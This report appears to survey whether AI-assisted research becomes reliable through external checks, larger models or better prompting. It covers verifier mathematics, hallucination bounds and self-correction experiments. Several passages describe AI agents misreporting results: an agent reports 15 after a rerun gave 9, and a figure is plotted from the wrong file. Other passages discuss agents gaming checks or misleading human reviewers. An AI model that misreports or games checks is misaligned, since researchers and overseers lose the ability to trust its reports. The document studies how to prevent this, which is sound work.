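# External verification, model scale and prompting as routes to reliable AI-assisted research

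## What is in dispute, and what counts as a separate check

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, analyse data, review literature and draft whole research papers. Many of their claims are wrong or rest on nothing a reader can inspect. Some researchers hold that the output becomes reliable only when something separate from the model checks it. Others expect larger models or better prompts to remove most of the errors.

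Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and the model writes by repeating that prediction. A harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code, sets the order of steps and records what happens. The model and harness together make an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and in which the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within that stage.

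AI systems already produce more research than referees can read. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a single release by OpenAI of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a fully automated paper at as little as $15.

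Different kinds of output go wrong in different ways. A proof may contain a step that does not follow. A data analysis may use the wrong sample even though its code runs without errors. A literature review may cite papers that do not exist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Galactica, a model trained on about 48 million papers and other reference materials, which produced authoritative-sounding falsehoods and invented references. Its public demonstration lasted only a short time.

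A full paper can contain all of these errors as well as bookkeeping errors, such as fabricated and misattributed numbers. A fabricated number is one that no run produced, while a misattributed number comes from a different run, metric or experiment than the one the paper names. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, records a case in which an agent plotted a paper's only figure from a different result file than the caption stated, so the figure contradicted the table on the same page. Misattribution is harder to spot than fabrication because anyone who searches the logs for the number will find it.

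### Reliability and yield

In this report, the generator is whatever produces a research claim, and the verifier is whatever decides whether to accept it. The verifier may be a model, a program, an experiment or a person. Reliability is the share of released claims that are correct. Yield is the share of generated claims that the system releases after checking. A third quantity, the share of generated claims that are correct, describes the generator alone.

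A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A generator makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are correct. The verifier accepts 80% of the correct claims and 2% of the wrong ones, which is 240 correct claims and 14 wrong ones. Reliability is about 94%, even though 70% of the generator's claims are wrong. Yield is about 25%, and the 746 withheld claims include 60 that were correct.

The result here depends almost entirely on the false pass rate, the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts. If that rate rises from 2% to 50%, the same system releases 240 correct claims and 350 wrong ones. Studies of verifiers often report recall, the share of real errors that the verifier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. Low recall means that errors get published, while low precision means that correct work is discarded or that people spend time investigating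 false flags.

Published failure rates do not always measure reliability in this sense. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow for economics papers in which a person could decline to publish. They count a declined paper as a contained failure rather than a failed run, which suits their aim of keeping bad claims out of print. But they divide by all runs started, so a workflow that withheld every paper would have a failure rate of zero. Readers also need to know how many papers were published to work out reliability from such a rate.

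### Six checks on one coefficient

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written paper that reports using panel data from the US Census Bureau and a two-way fixed effects regression. This method compares changes across places after removing stable differences between them and shocks common to all. The AI-written paper reports that a policy had a positive effect of 15 percentage points (the regression coefficient), with a p-value of 0.02. Here are six ways to check it, starting with the one closest to the generator.

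| Check | What it adds to the generator's own judgment | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads the paper in the same conversation | Nothing | The text says 15 and the table says 1.5 | A number that no run produced |
| The same model reads it in a fresh session | No new facts, but the earlier reasoning is out of view | A choice that looked sound only in the light of that reasoning | A misconception the model brings to every session |
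| Another company's model reads it | A different model's judgment | A misconception peculiar to the first model | A misconception both models share |
| A script reruns the analysis | The result of a computation | A fabricated or misattributed coefficient | A misleading comparison, faithfully reproduced |
| Someone repeats the analysis on new data | Facts absent from the first dataset | A chance result | A bias that recurs in the new data |
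| An outside expert reads it | Knowledge of the policy and the places | A second reform that reached the same places in the same year | A fault in code the expert never sees |

External verification is any check that draws on something other than the generator's own judgment, such as a rerun. Self-review, also called intrinsic self-correction, does not qualify because the model is only rereading its own output. Cross-model review, a check by a different model, qualifies only weakly if the two models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same items.

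Two readings by language models can be separate in several ways. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes whether the reviewer has seen the conversation that produced the work, whether it has reviewed the same work before, whether it is subordinate to the generator, and whether it is a different model. Song adds that using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a reviewer in a fresh session gets only the finished work and a standard review prompt. The drawback is that a reviewer who has never seen the request cannot notice when the work answers a different one.

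Reruns vary just as much in how thorough they are. A deterministic check, which is fixed code that gives the same verdict on the same input, can be thorough or shallow. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) built a gate that confirms that a logged run exists, finished and produced the required files. It compares numbers only where the task's acceptance criteria require it. If the gate were applied to the coefficient without such criteria, it would establish that a regression ran, but not whether the answer was 15. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends that checkers work from raw logs and original outputs rather than the agent's summaries.

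Even a full recomputation can miss a mismatch between the script and the paper's claim. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what actually runs, here the script) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A sound tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. If the script drops rural counties and the paper's claim covers "all counties", the rerun returns 15 and confirms a result for the wrong set of counties. They propose freezing the list of claims before any tool runs and writing each tool's version afresh from the frozen wording, so that one misreading does not spread to every tool.

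The table doesn't show who controls whether a result is accepted. An agent can rerun the regression, get 9, and report 15 anyway. Architectural separation means that the generator can neither make nor skip the decision to accept its output. It comes in degrees, and it can exist without separation of information, or the reverse. For example, a fresh session of the same model may be able to veto a result without having any new information, while an expert may give an agent a lot of new information about its paper that the agent is free to ignore.

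A human gate is a point that a workflow cannot pass without a person's approval. It gives that person control over whether the work continues, but the value of the approval depends on what the person can see. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. No task fully succeeded, because the output did not show where the fault was in the code.

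### The ladder of verification signals

Ding and colleagues order checks in a different way, by two criteria that they take to rise together. One is soundness: does a pass entail that the claim is true? The other is resistance to gaming: can the agent earn the pass without being right? This gives eight tiers, from the strongest down:

1. formal verifiers, such as proof assistants
2. executable tests
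3. physical experiments and simulators
4. grounding in cited sources
5. proxy rewards, which include learned scores that stand in for correctness
6. human experts
7. weak signals, such as agreement between agents
8. the model's own judgment

Most of the research that language-model agents do, they write, relies on the lower tiers.

The rerun of the coefficient belongs to tier 2. New data belongs to tier 2 or 3, depending on whether someone sets aside existing records or takes fresh measurements. All three readings by language models are at the bottom of the ladder. The expert is four tiers below a script, even though the table above places the expert furthest from the generator. Ding and colleagues rank experts lower because an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can fool an executable test.

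That seems right, but the ladder ranks checks by how hard they are to pass falsely, which says little about how much of a claim they cover. Someone who knows the region might point out a second reform that the dataset does not record, which rerunning the regression would not reveal. A low-tier check can therefore be the highest one available for the part of the claim that matters most.

The survey also says that the ladder "classifies checks, not systems". A rerun may have reproduced the number 15, while only a model's opinion supports the word "caused". A theorem can have a machine-checked proof even though only a model has checked that the formal statement matches the author's sentence. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of a paper tends to make the rest seem more credible, so a statement that a paper was "verified" needs to name the claim and the check.

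### Four positions

The strictest position is that no model or prompt makes research output reliable without a separate check. Chen states this most plainly, writing that scale and prompt engineering are "not sufficient" and that research integrity is an "architectural property". Scale here means more capability in the model itself, from more parameters, more training or more computation per answer. The supporting experiment covers eight tasks and a single model and never varies scale, so it provides little evidence about scale's effect.

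Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more fully in *Position* that taking the majority of a model's answers, or having it estimate its own confidence, measures the model's internal state, not whether the answer is true. If training has consistently instilled an error, every sample repeats it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly argues that training can make a model more fluent in scientific language without making each statement more reliable.

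*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes a research system that ties claims to evidence as it makes them, concludes that "verifiability is architectural". This thesis is narrower than Chen's, because a model could be right nearly always without leaving a record that lets readers confirm it.

A single generator would refute the strict position if, without a verifier, its claims on new tasks were correct as often as a field requires. Someone would have to check a sample of those claims, but as an experimenter outside the workflow. Evidence can support the strict position but not prove it. Such evidence would be error rates that stop falling as models grow, or that keep falling but stay too high.

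A more modest claim is that separation helps at any given level of capability, which is compatible with expecting models to improve enormously. Zhu and colleagues attribute reliability to "decision architecture", meaning where and in what order people and AI components may make choices, and how binding those choices are. They report far fewer failures from the same model inside a gated workflow.

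Their own theory puts a limit on the claim. In it a researcher divides a fixed amount of effort between a gate at one stage of the work and general oversight of the whole. The gate should get no effort when

χ · n · ψ_A ≤ ψ_Z

where n is the number of candidate outputs the model generates at that stage, χ describes how tightly those candidates cluster in quality, and ψ_A and ψ_Z are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight. The paper calls this case full automation. On its equations, though, the researcher's whole effort then goes into general oversight, which is some way from leaving the system alone.

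Experiments would support this position if adding a separate check, while keeping the model fixed, made the output more reliable for both weak and strong models. The position would lose support if the gain disappeared for strong models, or if the check reduced yield without improving reliability.

The view that scale will make separation unnecessary is easier to find in the writing of its critics than of its supporters. Zhu and colleagues describe the dominant framing as the idea that better-aligned and better-grounded models will produce more trustworthy science. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott come closest to this view, but their ideal is that people should verify anything that can be verified, and they expect language models to do the verifying reliably as those models improve. They report that detection of known errors has risen steeply with recent models, but caution that it drops when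 a paper contains several errors.

If they are right, scale removes the need for a human reader, and perhaps for much else in the table, but the output still has to be checked. There are therefore two separate predictions. The first, that the generator will need no verifier, would be supported if unchecked output caught up with checked output as models improve. The second is that a language model will be a good enough verifier. Evidence for this would be model reviewers that catch errors as well as reruns and experts do, on errors that nobody planted for the test. Both predictions would be weakened if the errors that remain in strong models' work are ones that other strong models also miss.

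Last, scale and separation may be complements, each worth more when the other is present. Kong and colleagues suggest that orchestration, provenance and feedback design are as important as model scale, which is close to this claim but does not imply that each makes the other more valuable. Song hints at complementarity on the verifier's side, since the value of a second model appears to depend on how capable that model is.

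Whether verification and a better generator look like complements depends partly on how the benefit is measured. If the invented verifier from earlier is paired with a generator that is right 90% of the time, it releases 720 correct claims and 2 wrong ones out of 1,000. The check adds about 10 percentage points of reliability, compared with about 64 for the weak generator, so by this measure it seems to be becoming redundant. But it now cuts the share of wrong claims by a factor of 36, up from 13, and the share of claims released rises from 25% to 72%.

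All of this assumes that the false pass rate stays at 2%, which it may not. The rate would rise if better generators made subtler errors, and fall if verifiers improved alongside them. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both the model and the workflow and reports reliability and yield for every combination. Zhu and colleagues used one model throughout. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare many models as verifiers, but do not compare workflows with and without a check.

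## Theory: what a check adds and when independence matters

How much a check improves the released claims depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the generator's claims that are correct, s the share of correct claims that the verifier passes, and f the false pass rate. As a share of all generated claims, the verifier releases ps that are correct and (1 − p)f that are wrong. These add up to the yield, so reliability, R, is

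R = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same two products to analyse imperfect verifiers. The example below applies the formula to two generators and two verifiers, with s fixed at 0.95. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | False pass rate (f) | Reliability (R) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.770 |
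| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.610 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.905 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.865 |

Starting from the top row, a developer can reach 0.93 by replacing the verifier or 0.94 by replacing the generator. In this sense, a better check and a better generator can substitute for each other. But their yields differ a lot. The strict verifier releases 61% of the weak generator's claims, while the lax one releases 90.5% of the strong generator's.

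The formula is easier to reason with in odds:

R / (1 − R) = p / (1 − p) × s / f

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by s/f. A reliability of 0.99 requires odds of 99 to 1. With s still at 0.95, the 60% generator then needs a false pass rate of about 1.4%, and the 90% generator needs about 8.6%. A generator that is right 99% of the time meets this target without a check. If s equals f, the verifier discards claims at random. If f is zero, reliability is perfect for any generator that is ever right, although the yield may be tiny.

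The analysis so far doesn't favor any position in the dispute. But f depends on which errors the generator makes as well as on the verifier, so a rate measured on planted errors, or on another model's errors, may be too optimistic.

### When two verifiers miss the same errors

Suppose a developer uses two verifiers, each of which misses 20% of errors, and releases a claim only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If their misses correlate, the joint miss rate is

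m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each verifier and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second verifier now catches only 40% of the errors that got past the first, instead of 80%.

With the same 60% generator and verifiers that each pass 95% of correct claims, released claims are 88% reliable after one verifier and 97% reliable after two independent ones. If the two verifiers' misses and wrongful rejections both correlate at 0.5, reliability is 92%, so more than half of the gain expected from the second verifier is lost.

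A third verifier may add almost nothing. Suppose verifiers of a certain kind all miss the same one error in nine, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Each one then misses 20% overall and two jointly miss 12%, as above. Three miss 11.2%, and adding more never brings the rate below 11.1%. Pairing the first verifier with a check that misses half of all errors, but does so independently, would lower the joint miss rate to 10%, which is better than adding the second, much more accurate verifier. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer a check of a different kind, such as a rerun, over another reader of the same kind. Its strength depends on how closely verifiers' misses correlate in practice, which only experiments can show.

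Asking the same verifier again is even worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computation between generating and checking, models repeated verdicts on the same candidate as dependent by giving each candidate its own probability of passing. A wrong claim with a 90% chance of passing each check has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, and those five acceptances would look like strong evidence that it was correct.

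### Does self-review add information?

A common objection to self-review is that it adds no information, because the verifier shares everything with the generator. Liu and colleagues make a version of this objection, citing a survey in which models' 99% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

The objection is right that a model rereading its own claim, without tools or new text, has no information beyond its training and its prompt. But the claim is only one sample of what the model can compute from that information, and a second reading applies more computation to it. Self-review raises reliability as long as the model passes its correct claims at a higher rate than its wrong ones (s > f). Even a badly calibrated internal signal can achieve this, provided it correlates with the truth.

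Recognising an error can also be much easier than avoiding it. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a long logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-correction works very well on SAT, but that the gains tend to be negligible or negative on tasks that need little reasoning and whose answers are hard to verify.

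Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that captures this, the generation-verification gap. It is the improvement in a generator's average score after someone reweights its answers by a verifier's verdicts. In self-review, both are the same model. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects answers to a single question, the gap is R − p, and the reliability formula gives

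R − p = p(1 − p)(s − f) / yield

This is positive exactly when s is greater than f. A generator with 99% accuracy can improve by only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score.

The study tested base models (models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. It sampled 128 answers to each question and one verification of each answer. On mathematics problems, almost no method of checking their own answers helped the smallest models. When models were prompted to reason before scoring, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training computation.

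On trivia questions, by contrast, the gap stayed below one percentage point as Qwen-2 models grew from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, even though accuracy rose from 14% to 41%. A model that hasn't learned an answer seems unable to recognise it either. Most models also failed to improve on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, although checking a sudoku is easy in principle. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was an exception, improving from about 9% to 26%.

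The claim that rereading "adds no information" is therefore roughly true for recalled facts but false for problems where more computation can expose the error. A research paper contains both. Rereading may reveal that a step in a derivation doesn't follow, but it is unlikely to show that a half-remembered citation has the wrong year.

Even where self-review helps, the gain shrinks with repetition. Song and colleagues retrained models on their own filtered answers and found that the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all the model sizes they tried. The answers also became less diverse, perhaps because the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely produced.

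*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) finds that with repeated revision, accuracy converges to the same value regardless of where it starts. For example, if each round keeps 95% of correct answers and fixes 20% of wrong ones, accuracy settles at 0.2 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 80%, so a model that began at 60% improves and one that began at 90% gets worse. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports cases in which self-correction broke more answers than it fixed.

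A verifier that only decides whether to release a claim has an easier job than one that must also correct it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separates detection from correction. A model's verdict on its first answer determined whether it revised the answer, but its confidence did not predict whether the revision was right. A model that can detect some of its errors but fix few of them might do better to withhold a claim it flags as wrong than to revise it.

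The relative generation-verification gap rises with scale, but it would rise to some extent even if larger models were no better at checking their own work. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.5 held constant, the formula gives a relative gap of 0.08 for a generator with 10% accuracy and 0.45 for one with 90%, though the verifier is no better. Song and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, which kept the generator fixed and changed the verifier. The gap grew with the verifier's capability, which supports the prediction that scale will produce better verifiers, at least on mathematics.

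*Mind the Gap* also kept the verifier fixed and found that the gap shrank as the generator became stronger. It attributes this to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. That may well be right, but a stronger generator also leaves less room for improvement. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, raising the generator's accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the absolute gap from 33 points to 9, even if the errors are just as easy to detect. So the paper does not establish a limit on what scale can do. The trivia result is its clearest warning for the scale position, but the models it tested are now old.

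Training can also make a model better at checking without making it larger. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicit training in verification made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions.

### Limits on the generator's accuracy

If p could rise to 1, the check would be unnecessary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, then define a yes/no test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

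Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

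The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that the rule labels valid has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates such errors at least as often as they appear in the error half of the test. A valid statement that the rule rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below this threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest must be on errors.

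The bound matters most for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Each person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict it. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model's error rate on such facts to be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, the model should be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

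The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb because it subtracts, among other terms, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the 20% figure holds only for a very large corpus.

The theorem about arbitrary facts holds for any learning algorithm, so it rules out one version of the scale position, in which a larger base model trained on the same text stops making this kind of error while remaining calibrated. More text may help, and better models do reduce other kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

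Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, and it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. The result therefore limits the scale position but does not refute it, because later training can teach a model to abstain. In its effect on reliability and yield, abstention is a check that the generator runs on itself.

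*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that developers have made hallucination harder to reduce by using benchmarks that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best strategy, so training for high scores rewards guesses. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. *I-CALM* (2026) applies a similar idea by stating the payoffs in the prompt, without changing the model.

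Abstaining when unsure only works if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model whose 99% intervals contain the truth 65% of the time will answer many questions it should decline. A model also can't recall the coefficient from a regression that nobody has run, much as it can't recall a birthday absent from its training data. A larger model may be better at running the regression, but it can't recall the result either.

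### Learning to detect errors from true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, show that a verifier can't, in general, learn to recognise a language model's errors by reading correct text, however much it reads. In their model, the set of true statements, K, belongs to a known, countable list of candidate sets, but the detector isn't told which one it is. The detector sees the members of K one at a time, in any order, and each one eventually appears. It can also test whether a statement belongs to any of the candidate sets, and whether the language model can produce it. After each step the detector guesses whether the language model ever produces anything outside K. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

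No detector can succeed in the following simple case. The candidate sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The language model can produce every number, so it errs unless the true set contains them all. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 over and over. The true set might be {1}, so the detector must eventually guess that the model errs. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector guesses "errs" again, then 3, and so on forever. Every number eventually appears, so the true set is the set of all positive whole numbers, which means the model never errs and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

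The underlying problem is that true examples never rule out a larger set of truths. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify K itself from true examples. That is a classic problem from the work of E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, and the answer for most collections is that it can't be done. (Their own illustration, in which the candidate sets are the multiples of each number, is a slip, since the smallest number that appears identifies the set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

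Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also sees every false statement, labelled as false. It then only has to check whether the language model can produce one of them.

The theoretical model allows the detector unlimited computation and data, so the negative result also applies to bigger detectors. But the result is about whether a language model ever errs, which is much harder to determine than whether a given claim is wrong. For one fixed claim, a detector can succeed in the limit with a trivial strategy of calling the claim false until it appears among the true statements. This is useless for new research because it means waiting until someone else has established the claim, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out checking claims one by one.

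Developers also train models on labelled errors. The theorem shows that no verifier, whatever its size, can certify models as error-free in general if it learns from correct text alone, but it doesn't rule out a large verifier trained on errors. Someone or something has to label those errors, so part of the external verification moves from the moment of release to the training of the verifier. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels this takes and what happens when some are wrong.

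In this framework, generating is easier than checking. As Karbasi and colleagues recount, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can always learn to generate new true statements from true examples alone. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, argue that generating valid statements is harder than classifying them. Both can be right because the tasks differ. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can stick to a narrow range of safe statements, while the base models Kalai and colleagues study have to match the whole distribution of text. A detector in Karbasi and colleagues' sense has to rule out any error in everything another system might produce. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) examines whether relaxing the notion of identification would avoid the negative results. In AI-assisted research, the assumption that verification is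 easier than generation therefore needs testing for each kind of claim.

### Many candidates and one imperfect verifier

Many systems generate candidates until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analyse this process when the verifier sometimes passes wrong answers. If each candidate for a single question is drawn afresh, an accepted candidate is correct with probability R whether it is the first or the fiftieth. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

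Across a mixture of questions, reliability falls. Stroebl and colleagues' formal model divides tasks into easy and hard, with values based on how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, performs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The language model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier is a set of unit tests that passes every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results.

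| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program released | Tasks with a wrong program released | Tasks with nothing released | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 71.6% |

The false pass rate stays at 25%, but the mix of tasks still open changes. The first attempt clears about 90% of the easy tasks, so 83% of those left are hard. By the third attempt, 58% of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt already does more harm than good.

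A more extreme case arises in research when there is nothing correct to find. Suppose a policy had no effect, and an agent runs 20 independent regressions to test it. If a verifier accepts any p-value below 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one regression passes. A verifier that receives only the passing regression cannot detect the other 19.

A different problem arises when a system submits the highest-scoring candidate instead of the first one that passes. If 1% of candidates contain a flaw that makes the verifier rate them above any correct answer, the chance of submitting a flawed answer rises from 1% with one candidate to 63% with 100. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when a model judged its own answers in a knockout tournament. The improvement from each round generally shrank, which they attribute to the surviving answers being more likely to benefit from the verifier's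 mistakes.

Stroebl and colleagues also tested resampling on real programs. They used the original unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier, and much more extensive tests to decide which programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution also dropped the decimal part of each number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

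Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment. The reliability formula predicts part of this, since R rises with p even if f stays the same. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

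This result limits scale only when the extra computation goes to more attempts at each answer. A stronger generator raises the ceiling, which supports the case for scale. A better verifier raises it too. With a proof assistant that never passes a wrong proof, the ceiling disappears and the only drawback of resampling is the computation it takes. *T1* (2025), which gives small models tools for checking their answers, proves in a toy setting that a more accurate verifier makes the chosen candidate more likely to be correct.

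*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* refines the picture by asking how many attempts a given verifier can support. Its basic rule is to draw N candidates and submit a random one from those that the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. On one task the chance of success is then

R × (1 − (1 − y)^N)

where y is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate. As N grows, this approaches R, which is the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also proves that, compared with a verifier that passes just as many correct candidates and no wrong ones, the loss is at most N times the average false pass rate. With a false pass rate of 0.1%, ten candidates cost at most one percentage point. At 10%, the bound for ten candidates is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

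## Experiments on prompting and on models reviewing their own work

In 2023 several groups reported that models became more accurate when they reviewed and revised their own answers, in one case by about 15 percentage points. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments and found that the gains had other causes.

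### The answer key behind the early successes

The procedure used three prompts. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. In two of the earlier studies, software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the model was right. Researchers call correct answers used in this way oracle labels. The model never saw the key, but it also never had a chance to revise a correct answer, because the loop had already ended.

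Huang and colleagues ran the review loop with and without the answer key on three sets of questions: school-level math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA). The table shows accuracy for the first answer and after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review with the answer key | Review without it |
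|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 43% |

When the answer key is used to decide whether a model must answer a multiple-choice question again, the model can infer that its previous answer was wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so the model can try another one. Guessing at random among the untried options would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent self-correction. The same guessing would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 91%, which is higher than GPT-4 actually scored.

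Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards switching. They also tried more neutral wordings, such as "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, but none of the three wordings tested raised either model above its first-answer accuracy. Llama 2 lost more than 20 percentage points in most cases. GPT-4-Turbo usually lost only one to three points on samples of 200 questions, which is too small a drop to show that reviewing did harm.

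Two other flaws had made self-correction look better than it was. The first was comparing it with methods that used less computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine answers per problem and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

The second was a weak first prompt. In one writing task, the text had to include the concepts on a given list, and the review prompt explained this requirement better than the first prompt did. With those prompts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after it.

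### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error detection and correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution and almost always agreed with each other. Software marked most of the solutions for the fifth.

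Five models then looked for the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best, but it correctly located the error, or reported that there was none, for only 53% of solutions. PaLM 2, reviewing its own work, was right on at most 25%. Asking about each step separately helped models locate errors, but it also made them flag more error-free solutions.

To test repair, the researchers had software cut each solution off just before the first error. PaLM 2 then wrote a different next step and continued from there. Depending on the task, between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the software chose the cutoff point at random. Retrying from the right place was therefore enough to correct some wrong answers, even though PaLM 2 never read an explanation of the error.

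The method also made some answers wrong that had been right despite a faulty step, so its value depends on how accurate the model already is. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. They estimated the loss from only 45 solutions.

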